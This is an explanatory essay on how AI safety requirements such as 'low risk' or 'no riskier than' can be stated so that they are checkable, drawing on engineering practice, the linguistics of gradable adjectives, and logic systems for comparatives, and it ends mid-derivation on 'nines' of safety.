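# Stating AI safety thresholds and comparisons so that they can be checked

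## What a safety requirement needs before it can be checked

A safety requirement is a statement of how safe a system must be before people may build it, sell it or keep it running. Engineers have long written such statements for aircraft and nuclear plants, and developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now write them too. Many of the AI requirements rely on words of degree, for example by requiring that the risk be "low" or no higher than before.

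Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February is a typical case. It rated the AI developer's models on four kinds of catastrophic risk, including sabotage by an AI model and help with biological weapons. Two ratings were "very low but not negligible", one was "very low", and one was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (roughly, AI acting on aims that its developers would reject) from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can see that the rating went up, but it is much harder to tell by how much, or what finding would have shown either rating to be wrong.

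Engineers often defend a system with a safety case, a structured argument that it is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the claims in a safety case as true-or-false statements about a property of a particular object. "The risk is low" is worded like a claim, but no test or proof can support or refute it until someone specifies what would make it true or false.

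### Three requirements for one assistant

Suppose that a company is about to replace its AI assistant with a new one, which will handle 1,000,000 requests a month. Its safety team has drafted three requirements for the new assistant:

- **R1.** The risk of serious harm from the assistant is low.
- **R2.** The assistant completes at least four nines of requests without serious harm.
- **R3.** The assistant is no riskier than the one it replaces.

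All three depend on gradable terms, words such as "safe", "risky" or "low" that can apply to a greater or lesser degree. A degree is a point on the term's scale. R1 uses the positive form, a gradable term with no number or comparison. It is true if the risk reaches the standard for "low", which speakers normally leave to the context. R2 uses a measure phrase, which names a degree by number and unit. "Four nines" is engineers' shorthand for 99.99%, so R2 allows at most 1 request in 10,000 to end in serious harm, or 100 of the month's million. R3 uses a comparative, which orders two degrees without naming either. Its baseline is the old assistant.

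Real documents mix these forms. In another 2026 assessment, Anthropic rated a risk "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. This combines a positive form ("very low") with a comparative ("higher than"). Each half needs its own check because one could be true while the other is false.

Nobody could test R2 or R3 as written, even though both look more exact than R1. This is true of R2 even though it contains a number.

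### The missing parts

NASA's checklist for writing requirements, published in its systems engineering handbook, lists "safe" as an unverifiable term, along with "adequate", "sufficient", "robust" and "small". NASA instead asks for tolerances such as "less than" or "greater than or equal to", explicit assumptions, the environment in which the product will operate, and criteria for verifying the result. Adapted to an AI assistant, a safety requirement of this kind has six parts.

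| Part | R1 ("low") | R2 ("at least four nines") | R3 ("no riskier than") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | "serious harm", undefined | "serious harm", undefined | missing |
| Exposure | missing | requests, over no stated period | missing |
| System version and conditions of use | missing | missing | missing for both assistants |
| Standard or baseline | no stated standard | 99.99% | the old assistant, at no stated date |
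| Strict or non-strict inequality | unclear | non-strict | non-strict |
| Evidence that would settle it | missing | missing | missing |

A safety requirement needs to define the harmful event first, because its other parts count occurrences of that event. Anthropic's February report uses "catastrophic" in what the company calls its plain meaning, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. California's AI law SB 53 has a numerical definition that an inspector can check an incident against. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

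The choice of definition can change the result substantially. Anterola and colleagues compare two figures for cybercrime: $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, and an estimate of about $500 billion a year in damage worldwide. Part of this thirtyfold difference comes from unreported crime and wider coverage, and part comes from definition, since the larger figure includes spending on defence but excludes reputational damage. Defining one term also helps little if related terms remain undefined. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case in which a firm called RobotCorp replaced Google DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" with a quantified threshold, but still relied on "stealth" and "basic situational awareness", which nobody had adequately defined.

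Exposure is the quantity over which one counts a risk, such as requests, hours, people or years. Anterola and colleagues give it a factor of its own in their model of expected harm from misuse:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attack attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. If P and h stay the same, ten times as many attempts cause ten times the harm. R2 specifies requests but not the period over which to count them. Suppose the assistant gets a million requests a month, and 300 end in serious harm in January and 50 in each of the other eleven months. The year's total is 850 in 12 million, which is within four nines, but January alone is at three times the limit. R3 is less complete because it leaves out exposure, which affects whether the new assistant is "riskier". If the new assistant is half as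 likely as the old one to cause harm on any request, but people send it three times as many requests, harmful events rise by half.

A safety requirement also has to specify which assistant it covers, including the version. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products run on another company's model, which may change outside the product owner's control, so a result for one version may not hold for the version in use a month later. The conditions of use are just as important, because one model can meet a requirement under one form of release and fail it under another. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model: 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. They acknowledge that these factors are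 illustrative guesses.

R1 has no stated standard. R3 has a baseline, the old assistant, but leaves unclear whether that means the assistant on its first day or after two years of repairs. The old assistant's risk may also be unknown. Lee and colleagues note that developers often compare AI systems with human or automated systems that nobody ever formally certified.

Whether a limit is strict or allows equality matters for counts and comparisons. An incident that injures exactly 50 people falls outside a definition that begins at "more than 50". An exact copy of the old assistant, in the same use, meets a requirement to be "no riskier than" the old one but fails a requirement to be "safer than" it. The distinction hardly matters for a probability estimated from a sample, because a sample can't be used to distinguish "below 1 in 10,000" from "at most 1 in 10,000".

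Finally, whoever checks a requirement needs access to the evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes a developer who announces that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark. To evaluate this claim, an outsider needs the prompts, the protocol for judging answers, the scoring rubric and an identifier for the model version. Typically the developer withholds the prompts and leaves out the instructions to raters. Anterola and colleagues similarly complain that company thresholds often depend on internal proprietary tests. Even invited reviewers may see little of the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to go on when they wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

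A safety statement can also be true when the published evidence for it is inadequate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research. It found the survey behind the rating weak, because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence from its own evaluations and because no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The rating may well have been true, but since "very low" does not specify a probability, METR's agreement does not show that the two organisations had the same probability in mind.

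With all six parts in place, R2 might read as follows. In each calendar month, for version 2.3 of the assistant, with its safety filter on and only registered adults as users, the probability that a request leads within 30 days to a hospital admission or a financial loss above $10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000. An outside auditor will trace a random sample of the month's requests, and will accept that the requirement was met for that month if a 95% upper bound on the probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000. This version is long, and people could still argue about whether a given request "led to" a given loss, but they would be arguing about individual cases and would have an agreed way to count them.

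### Probability, rate and confidence

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is, here the event that one request leads to serious harm. A rate is a number of events per unit of exposure, and it can be larger than 1. If each request has a probability of 1 in 10,000 of causing serious harm, a million requests a month give an expected rate of 100 harmful requests a month. The probability of at least one harmful request in the month is, if requests are independent of one another,

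1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000,000

which is 1 for all practical purposes. So "the risk of serious harm" from this one assistant could be 1 in 10,000, or 100 a month, or a near certainty, and each answer would be correct for its own exposure. Company reports switch scales too. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues both that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that a severe, pervasive and unknown form of misalignment is "very unlikely". "Low" there grades an amount of harm weighted by its chance, while "very unlikely" grades a chance alone.

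The count in an assistant's logs also differs from the probability that produced it, because the count varies by chance. Suppose an assistant's true probability of harm is exactly 1 in 10,000. It meets R2 if R2 concerns the probability. If R2 concerns the monthly count, the same assistant fails in about 47% of months, because it has more than 100 harmful requests in those months. A slightly worse assistant, at 1.1 in 10,000, fails R2 on probability but passes on the count in about 18% of months, when it has 100 or fewer harmful requests.

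Because of this luck, test results come with a confidence level, which is how often the test procedure gives a correct bound. In the rewritten R2, 1 in 10,000 is the bound on the assistant's failure rate, and 95% is the confidence level of the auditor's method. A larger sample can raise the confidence level without making the assistant any safer.

Ratings in words tend to blur the level of risk with the uncertainty about it. "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" keeps them separate, but the August rating for misalignment apparently did not. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that its claims supported "very low" for the pathways it had analysed, but chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. Mowshowitz thinks the cautious rating was right, and it may have been, but someone who sees only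 the word "low" cannot tell whether the estimated harm went up, which would call for more safeguards, or the estimate became less certain, which would call for more testing.

### Meeting a requirement and choosing one

"Checking" can mean verification or validation, which engineers treat as separate tasks. In NASA's account, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product achieves its intended purpose in the intended environment. The requirements need validating too, because a product can meet all of them even if they were wrong from the start.

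R2 could pass verification and still be the wrong requirement. It counts requests, so a request that helps an attacker shut down a hospital network uses one of the month's 100 permitted failures, the same as a request that costs one customer some savings. R3 would allow a dangerous assistant if the old one was equally dangerous. Hardly anyone would object to R1 as an aim, but nobody can verify it. Making a requirement easier to verify often means replacing what people care about with something they can count, and someone has to defend that replacement during validation.

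A useful test from NASA's checklist is to consider the worst that could happen if the tolerance were doubled or tripled. For R2, doubling it would mean 200 harmful requests a month. If the safety team cannot explain why 100 is tolerable and 200 is not, the limit is arbitrary even though it is exact.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

AI developers and lawmakers usually state such limits as thresholds, which trigger further action when a system crosses them. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of harm of a stated severity. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen, that triggers safeguards or a decision. A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. R2 would be a risk threshold if it stated the severity of the harm.

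The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats the choice among compute, risk and capability thresholds as a trade-off. Compute is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger, because better algorithms can produce a high-risk model with less of it. Risk thresholds are the most directly linked to what happens to people, and aviation regulators use them to limit catastrophic failures per flight hour. But aviation has long records and well-understood ways of failing, which AI lacks. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, though a capability test may miss how people will use the system once it is available.

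The same models can therefore be above one threshold and below another. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two findings are consistent because a model may be able to speed up research a good deal before that ability makes a catastrophe likely. Evidence that the risks were low would therefore not show that the models were still below the early warning threshold.

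## How words such as "safe" and "riskier" get their meaning

Linguists have worked out in some detail how words of degree get their meaning, mostly using examples such as "tall" and "hot". "Low" in R1 and "riskier" in R3 have the same grammar as these words, so we can use the same formulas to find which part of each requirement is missing.

### Degrees and standards

The leading approach, degree semantics, treats a gradable adjective as a link between things and degrees on a scale. *Measurement scales*, a linguistic survey, describes a scale as a set of degrees ordered along a dimension, such as height or cost. A measure function takes a thing and returns its degree. For the assistants, let risk(x) be the probability that a request to assistant x ends in serious harm. If the new assistant's probability is 2 in 10,000, then risk(new) = 0.0002.

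Cariani, Santorio and Wellwood, in *Positive gradable adjective ascriptions without positive morphemes*, set out the usual formulas for the positive form and the comparative. Here μ is the measure function for heat, and std_c is the standard for "hot" in the context c:

"Miami is hot": μ(Miami) ≥ std_c

"Miami is hotter than Barcelona": μ(Miami) > μ(Barcelona)

"Miami is hot" and "Miami is hotter than Barcelona" don't imply each other. Suppose the standard for "hot" is 100°F. If Miami is at 95°F and Barcelona at 87°F, Miami is hotter than Barcelona but doesn't count as hot. If Miami is at 105°F and Barcelona at 110°F, Miami is hot even though Barcelona is hotter.

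R1 and R3 have similar formulas, except that "low" points down the scale and so reverses the inequality:

R1: risk(new) ≤ std_c(low)

R3: risk(new) ≤ risk(old)

R3 is the denial of "the new assistant is riskier than the old one", which would be written risk(new) > risk(old). The right side of R3 is a fact about a system, which an auditor could in principle measure. The right side of R1 is a quantity that depends on c, the situation in which someone uses the sentence, and an auditor cannot find it by testing the assistant.

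English has no word for this standard. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally (2005) assume that a plain adjective comes with a silent element, "pos", which turns "expensive" into "having a cost that meets the standard for a comparison class". The comparison class is a group of similar things that the speakers have in mind. Kennedy and McNally's example is the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap for a space mission. "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive" is therefore false in a conversation about space missions, but true in a conversation about things named Pathfinder, which include mountain bikes and sport utility vehicles.

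The developer and the hospital that buys the new assistant could likewise disagree about R1 while agreeing on every measurement. Suppose the assistant's risk of doing harm is 1 in 10,000 per request, most chatbots do harm ten times as often, and most medical devices do harm one hundredth as often. The assistant's risk may then be low for a chatbot but high for a medical device.

Syrett, Kennedy and Lidz (2010), in *Meaning and Context in Children's Understanding of Gradable Adjectives*, list the interests and expectations of the people talking as influences alongside the comparison class. A parent and an investor may both compare the assistant with other chatbots but apply different standards for "low" because they have different things to lose.

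### Do the words need degrees at all?

Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, argued against degree semantics that the meaning of "taller" should come from the meaning of "tall". In English and many other languages, the comparative is built on the positive. For example, "taller" contains "tall", but nothing in "tall" corresponds to "pos". Klein also found the appeal to degrees circular. The only workable definition of a person's degree of height, Klein thought, is the class of all things neither taller nor shorter than that person, which already uses "taller".

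Klein's alternative has comparison classes but no degrees. In a given context, "tall" divides the comparison class into things that are definitely tall, things that are definitely not tall, and an undecided group in the middle, which Klein calls the extension gap. Narrowing the class can move a thing from one group to another. "An" is not a long word among English words generally, but it is long in a class that contains only words of one or two letters. The comparative then needs only the positive form and a choice of class:

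x is taller than y if, for some comparison class, x counts as tall and y counts as not tall.

A further rule, the Consistency Postulate, requires every such division to respect the underlying order. If a person counts as tall in some class, anyone in that class who is at least as tall must count as tall too.

Under this account, R3 is true if no comparison class makes the new assistant count as risky and the old one as not risky. That has a practical attraction. Klein points out that one can check who is taller by standing two people side by side, without measuring either. An auditor might likewise find out which of two assistants is riskier by giving both the same requests, without a good estimate of either one's risk in ordinary use. (The auditor would still have to argue that the order on the test requests is the order in ordinary use.)

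In *Gradable Adjectives Denote Measure Functions, Not Partial Functions*, Kennedy (1999) replied to Klein with sentences such as "A Volvo is safer than a Fiat is dangerous", which sound wrong. Klein's account does not obviously explain why. On his account, the sentence should mean that some way of drawing the lines makes the Volvo count as safe and the Fiat not count as dangerous, and that meaning is easy to understand. An account based on degrees can explain the problem, because "safe" and "dangerous" yield different kinds of degrees that speakers cannot place in one order.

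Some sentences of this shape are acceptable, but they compare how far each thing lies beyond its own standard. "The Cubs are as old as the White Sox are young" compares how far one baseball team is beyond the standard for "old" with how far the other is beyond the standard for "young". It also implies that the Cubs are old and the White Sox are young. A developer who announced that its model was "as safe as the rival's is dangerous" would therefore be claiming that its own model is safe and that the rival's is dangerous, as well as comparing the two. Nobody could check these claims without knowing both standards.

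Cariani and colleagues offer a third account, which starts from a problem for degree semantics. "Miami is hotter than Barcelona" and "Miami is warmer than Barcelona" are true in the same cases, so "hot" and "warm" seem to have the same measure function. If "pos" derives the standard from the measure function, the two words should also have the same standard, but a warm day is often not a hot one. Words for risk behave similarly. "Tinier" and "smaller" put risks in the same order, but a small risk need not be tiny.

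In their solution, an adjective describes states. "Hot", for example, describes states such as Miami's having a certain amount of heat. It supplies a background ordering of all heat states, including cold ones, and a threshold property, which holds only of states far enough up the ordering to count as hot in the context. The positive form ("hot") uses the threshold property, while the comparative ("hotter") uses only the background ordering. "Hot" and "warm" share an ordering but have different thresholds.

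Cariani and colleagues also discuss a contrast that matters for R3. If Al is taller than Bill by a barely visible amount, "Al is taller than Bill" is true, but "Compared to Bill, Al is tall" sounds odd or even false. The same contrast holds between "the new assistant is safer than the old one" and "compared with the old assistant, the new one is safe". The first is true even if the risk has fallen by only one part in a billion, so a purchaser who wants a noticeable improvement has to state how large it must be.

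The three accounts differ more on how sentences are built than on where standards come from. Context supplies a degree in degree semantics, a comparison class and a way of dividing it in Klein's account, and a threshold for each word in Cariani and colleagues' account. None of them builds a fixed cutoff into the meaning of "low", so R1 is incomplete whichever account is right. Degrees are the convenient choice for safety requirements because these need arithmetic. Cariani and colleagues show that their main idea also works with degrees if each adjective has its own threshold, written θ (theta).

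### Vagueness and the sorites argument

Even after the speakers have agreed on a comparison class and on what matters to them, "low" has no sharp edge. Philosophers describe this as tolerance. A vague word, as van Rooij, in *Vagueness and linguistics*, explains, is insensitive to small changes in the things it describes. Tolerance looks harmless, but it leads to an ancient puzzle, the sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. Here is a version for R1:

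1. A risk of 1 in a million per request is low.
2. For any number n, if a risk of n in a million is low, then a risk of n + 1 in a million is also low.
3. Therefore, a risk of 1,000,000 in a million is low.

The conclusion is absurd, since it describes an assistant that does serious harm on every request. Yet it follows from the first premise just by applying the second 999,999 times. The first premise is hard to deny for most purposes, and anyone who doubts it can start from a smaller risk. The remaining option is to reject premise 2, but then there must be some number n for which a risk of n in a million is low and a risk of n + 1 in a million is not. It seems incredible that the ordinary meaning of "low" includes such a cutoff.

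Klein discusses a helpful idea from the philosopher Hans Kamp. A vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, each with an exact line somewhere in the extension gap. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. Premise 2 is then false, because every sharpening has a last risk that counts as low. But that last risk is not the same on every sharpening, so there is no hidden boundary to find. Some philosophers find it strange that "there is a last low risk" can be true when no risk is definitely the last. Still, the idea explains how someone can reject the argument without being able to name the point at which it fails.

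It also explains what setting a limit does. Klein gives the example of a context in which speakers stipulate that the line for "tall" is five foot seven. A safety team that defines "low" as "at most 1 in 10,000 per request" is likewise choosing one sharpening from many. Under that definition, every risk either counts as low or does not, so R1 is either true or false, and evidence can bear on which. Because the team chose the limit rather than discovering what "low" already meant, no survey of English speakers would show that the limit was really 1.1 in 10,000.

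A limit of 1 in 10,000 is not wrong just because 1.01 in 10,000 is hardly different, since the same objection applies to any exact limit. It is better to argue about consequences, such as the extra injuries that a looser limit would allow or the useful services that a tighter one would prevent. A team also cannot define "low" however it likes. If it counted 3 in 10,000 as low but not 2 in 10,000, it would break the order of the scale. Counting 1 in 10 as low would respect the order but mislead most readers, who would take the word in its ordinary sense. The number therefore needs to appear wherever the word does. Without it, readers can tell only the direction of a change such as Anthropic's from "very low" to "low".

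### Does "safe" mean free of danger?

Many requirements use "safe" instead of "low risk", but the two terms differ in meaning. Kennedy and McNally sort adjectives by whether their scales have end points, and by whether their standards are relative, which vary with context, or absolute, which come from the scale itself. "Tall" has a relative standard, while "empty" has an absolute one because it requires that there be nothing inside. If "safe" works like "empty", an assistant is safe only if it poses no danger at all, and no assistant now in use meets that standard.

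Modifiers such as "completely" help to settle the matter, because they make sense only with certain kinds of scale.

| Modifier | "safe" | "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| completely | natural | odd |
| almost | natural | odd in most contexts |
| slightly | odd | natural |

"Completely safe" makes sense because safety has a maximum, the point at which no danger remains. "Completely dangerous" is odd because speakers do not think of danger as having a highest degree, even though a probability of harm cannot exceed 1. The scale behind an ordinary word need not match the mathematical scale that engineers use for the same subject. "Completely low" is as odd as "completely tall", which suggests that "low" has a relative standard.

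The scale for "safe" has a maximum, but Rotstein and Winter, in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, give good reasons to think that plain "safe" does not require it. They call "safe", "clean" and "healthy" total adjectives because each describes the lack of something, and "dangerous", "dirty" and "sick" partial adjectives because each describes the presence of some of it. On their account, a thing is safe if its danger is no greater than what counts as zero danger in the context. The standard for "dangerous" can be anywhere on the danger scale.

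Something can count as free of dirt or risk while still having a little. Rotstein and Winter take an example from the linguist D. A. Cruse, who noted that a knife clean enough for the kitchen may not be clean enough for surgery. Cruse nevertheless put "clean" at a single point at the end of the scale. Rotstein and Winter object that people can say "Both towels are clean but the red towel is cleaner than the blue one", which would make no sense if all clean things were equally clean, and that "completely clean" would then add nothing to "clean". Likewise, it makes sense to say that two assistants are safe but one is safer, and "completely safe" is a stronger claim than "safe". The evidence is the judgments of the linguists and the speakers they consulted, which most readers can check against their own.

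A requirement that an assistant be "completely safe" therefore means that the probability of harm must be zero, which no sample of requests could confirm. If the requirement is only that it be "safe", the author still has to say how much danger counts as none. This leaves less unspecified than R1 does, since readers will at least expect the amount to be close to zero.

Rotstein and Winter also show that something can be "not dangerous" without being "safe". They describe a bumpy road as "almost dangerous" because it is certainly not safe, but a careful driver could cope with it. Similarly, a model judged not dangerous in an evaluation may still not be safe.

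### A safety claim as a claim about every foreseen state

Some safety engineers want to reserve "safe" for something stricter than a small probability of harm. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research into industrial disasters to argue that reliability is not safety. They argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe however well it scores on performance measures such as the area under the curve (AUC), which is commonly used for machine-learning models.

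For Kroll and colleagues, a safety claim covers all the states that the analysts foresee, both of the system and of its surroundings. In each of them, the system must avoid a defined set of losses. They contrast this with risk management, which tries to keep the probability of loss below a tolerable level. In symbols, the two claims might look like this:

Safety claim: for every foreseen state s, no loss occurs in s

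Tolerated risk: P(loss) ≤ p

R2 belongs on the second line, since it tolerates serious harm in a small share of requests. Neither R2 nor the safety claim implies the other. If the assistant does serious harm once in a million requests, in a situation its developers foresaw, the safety claim is false but R2 is still true. If it does no harm in any foreseen situation but often does harm in ways nobody foresaw, the safety claim is true and R2 may be false.

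Kroll and colleagues distrust tolerated probabilities partly because of how the figures are produced. Organisations often multiply together failure probabilities for separate components, some of which the manufacturers merely assert, and then ignore the result because it is tiny. Accidents can also happen when no component has failed. Kroll and colleagues cite Chernobyl, where investigators found no such failure. Evidence from one setting can also mislead in another. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8, and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence. The MAX-8 version had key differences that nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

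Kroll and colleagues are surely right that the two claims are different and that a benchmark score establishes neither. The word "foreseen" is a weak point in their own claim, because a team with little imagination has fewer states to cover and can support its safety claim more easily. They recognize this danger, since they list limited imagination among the causes of past disasters and say that safety in an absolute sense can only be falsified, never claimed.

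The stricter claim also does little to distinguish one general-purpose assistant from another. Developers usually know of some kinds of request that still get past their safeguards. If any of these can lead to a defined loss, the safety claim is already false for both the better assistant and the worse one. Kroll and colleagues would probably agree and recommend redesigning the larger system, including the people and organisations around the model, until the hazard is gone. This is realistic for some hazards. If an AI agent has no means of sending more than $500 without a person's approval, engineers may be able to prove this for every state of the payment software. Nobody can list all the states of an open conversation, so for harmful advice a bound on probability may be the best available claim.

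The definition fits Rotstein and Winter's analysis of the word "safe" fairly well. It keeps the idea that a safe thing has no danger, and it gives the foreseen states and the defined losses as the context in which the danger must be zero.

### Comparatives in a form that a computer can check

Once a requirement has a formula, software can work out what follows from it. One formula for the comparative, the A-not-A analysis, is particularly convenient. Let risky(x, δ) mean that x is at least as risky as the degree δ (delta). Then "the new assistant is riskier than the old one" becomes:

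∃δ (risky(new, δ) ∧ ¬risky(old, δ))

In words, there is some degree of risk that the new assistant reaches and the old one does not. If the new assistant's risk is 3 in 10,000 and the old one's is 2 in 10,000, then 2.5 in 10,000 is such a degree. R3 denies that any such degree exists, which is the same as saying that the old assistant reaches every degree that the new one reaches:

∀δ (risky(new, δ) → risky(old, δ))

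A rival to the A-not-A analysis compares the highest degree that each thing reaches. In *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives*, Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2019) prefer A-not-A because it needs only first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), which has good automated provers.

Their system turns English sentences into formulas, starting from a grammatical tree for each sentence in a formalism called Combinatory Categorial Grammar (the CCG of the title). Another program, ccg2lambda, gives each word a fragment of a formula and combines the fragments by following the tree. The researchers then add axioms about degrees and pass the formulas and axioms to Vampire, a theorem prover that can also do arithmetic. The system answers "yes" if Vampire proves the conclusion from the premises and "no" if it proves the negation of the conclusion.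 If Vampire can prove neither, the system looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is not, and answers "unknown" if it finds one.

One of the proofs that Haruta and colleagues work through concerns the heights of two people, Mary and Harry. With the assistants in their place, it goes as follows, where θ is the standard for "safe":

- **Premise 1.** The new assistant is safer than the old one: ∃δ (safe(new, δ) ∧ ¬safe(old, δ))
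- **Premise 2.** The old assistant is safe: safe(old, θ)
- **Conclusion.** The new assistant is safe: safe(new, θ)

The proof needs one axiom, a version of Klein's Consistency Postulate for degrees. If x reaches some degree that y does not, then x reaches every degree that y reaches:

∃δ (F(x, δ) ∧ ¬F(y, δ)) → ∀e (F(y, e) → F(x, e))

If F is "safe", x is the new assistant and y is the old one, then premise 1 is the left side of the axiom. The right side follows, so the new assistant reaches every degree that the old one reaches. By premise 2, the old assistant reaches θ, so the new one does too.

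The proof never uses the value of θ, so the argument is valid for any standard that stays the same from premise to conclusion. A developer can conclude that a new system is safe by showing that it is safer than an old one, but only if someone has already established that the old one was safe. That requires a value for θ, which the prover can't supply. In their next paper, *Logical Inferences with Comparatives and Generalized Quantifiers*, Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2020) use a default threshold for each adjective and leave the choice of comparison class and standard to future work.

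Numbers can make the conclusions more definite. In one test problem, a firm called ITEL won more orders than another called APCOM, which won ten. The system correctly derives that ITEL won at least eleven. Similarly, if R3 is true and the old assistant's risk is at most 1 in 10,000, so is the new assistant's.

That problem comes from FraCaS, a collection of difficult inferences that linguists assembled in the 1990s. The 2019 system used grammatical trees that the researchers had prepared by hand. The 2020 version used automatic parsers, and its developers compared it with BERT, an early language model from Google.

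| System | Adjectives (22 problems) | Comparatives (31 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Haruta and colleagues, 2019, trees made by hand | 100% | 94% |
| Haruta and colleagues, 2020, automatic parsing | 86% | 77% |
| The same, with hand-written corrections | 95% | 84% |
| BERT | 45% | 58% |

Most of the errors came from parsing the English. For example, one parser took "cleverer" for a noun, and the score for comparatives rose from 77% to 84% after the researchers added rules for errors of this kind. A safety team that writes its requirements as formulas from the start doesn't need to parse English. The scores deserve some caution because Haruta and colleagues developed their system partly on the FraCaS problems, which have no separate test set, and because 31 problems is a small sample. On another 105 problems that the researchers assembled, the 2020 system scored 77% and BERT scored 55%.

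*Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives* (Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2025) describes a similar system for Japanese. The system answered 84.5% of 71 problems correctly, compared with an average of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o over six versions of the prompt. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. In one of its mistakes, GPT-4o concluded from "PC-6082 is faster than ITEL-XZ" that the PC-6082 was fast. People make the same mistake when they read that a model is "safer than the previous model" and conclude that it is safe, because that inference needs premise 2, which the comparative does not provide.

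Mikami and colleagues also found that some comparisons change their meaning in translation. In English, "John is as heavy as Bob" normally means that John is at least as heavy as Bob. The Japanese counterpart means only that their weights are close, and it can be true when John is slightly lighter. The system represents this closeness with a small margin. One axiom assumes that nothing has a weight too near the standard for "heavy", so two things within the margin of each other are either both heavy or both not heavy. This assumption keeps borderline cases, and therefore the sorites argument, out of the system. Another Japanese construction, "izyoo-ni", means "heavier than Jiro" but also presupposes that Jiro is heavy. A bilingual contract could therefore contain two different versions of R3. If the English text required the new assistant to be "as safe as" the old one, a literal Japanese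 translation might accept an assistant that was slightly riskier.

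## Units of safety: probabilities, nines and exposure

Of the three requirements, only R2 contains a measure phrase, "at least four nines". The phrase applies to the share of requests that the assistant completes without serious harm, not to the word "safe", which is hard to combine with a measure phrase in English. People say "two metres tall", but not "four nines safe" or "1 in 10,000 risky".

### Why nothing is "four nines safe"

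*Measure phrases as modifiers of adjectives* (Schwarzschild, 2005) describes a measure phrase as giving the size of a gap between two points on a scale. In "John is 2 inches taller than Mary", the gap is between Mary's height and John's. A comparative always supplies a gap, so "five dollars more expensive" and "2 percentage points more likely" are fine. A plain adjective supplies only one point, and most plain adjectives can't take a measure phrase, so "five dollars expensive", "50 decibels loud" and "2 percentage points likely" are bad English.

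"Tall", "wide", "deep", "thick", "old", "long" and "high" are exceptions. Schwarzschild gives these words a second meaning that does supply a gap, from the bottom of the scale up to the thing's own degree. "Five feet tall" means that this gap divides into five one-foot parts. "Five feet short" fails because the scale of shortness has no bottom. Something else could always be taller, and so less short, so the gap below any short thing is infinite.

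Which adjectives have the second meaning is largely an accident of each language. German speakers say "100 Tonnen schwer" ("100 tons heavy"), while Spanish and Russian have no phrases of this kind. So the oddity of "four nines safe" isn't evidence that safety can't be measured. Loudness has a good unit, even though English speakers don't use it with "loud".

"Safe" may have the same problem as "short", though Schwarzschild does not discuss it. Since danger has no highest degree in ordinary speech, the scale of safety has a maximum but no minimum to count up from. "99.99% safe" is acceptable English, but like "99% full", it expresses a share of the way to a maximum. It does not specify whether that share is of requests, users or days.

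Safety engineers attach a number to a noun, as in "a risk of 1 in 10,000" or "a reliability of 99.99%", but the reader still has to know what the number counts. Schwarzschild, in *From possible individuals to scalar segments*, compares "10ºC hotter", which relies on an established system of measurement, with "a boxcar longer", which tells listeners little unless they know how long a boxcar is. A nine has an exact definition, like a degree Celsius, but to understand what it means in practice, readers also need to know what counts as a failure and over how much use, just as they need to know the length of a boxcar.

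### The mathematics of nines

Engineers already used nines for the availability of services and the purity of materials when the mathematician Terence Tao, in *Nines of safety* (2021), proposed them as a general unit for the chance of avoiding a very bad outcome. If q is the probability of failure, the number of nines k is

k = −log₁₀ q, or equivalently q = 10^(−k)

A failure probability of 1 in 10 corresponds to one nine, 1 in 100 to two nines, and R2's limit of 1 in 10,000 to four. A system that is certain to fail has zero nines, and one that could never fail would have infinitely many.

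Halving the failure probability adds the same small amount wherever one starts:

−log₁₀(q/2) = −log₁₀ q + log₁₀ 2 ≈ k + 0.30

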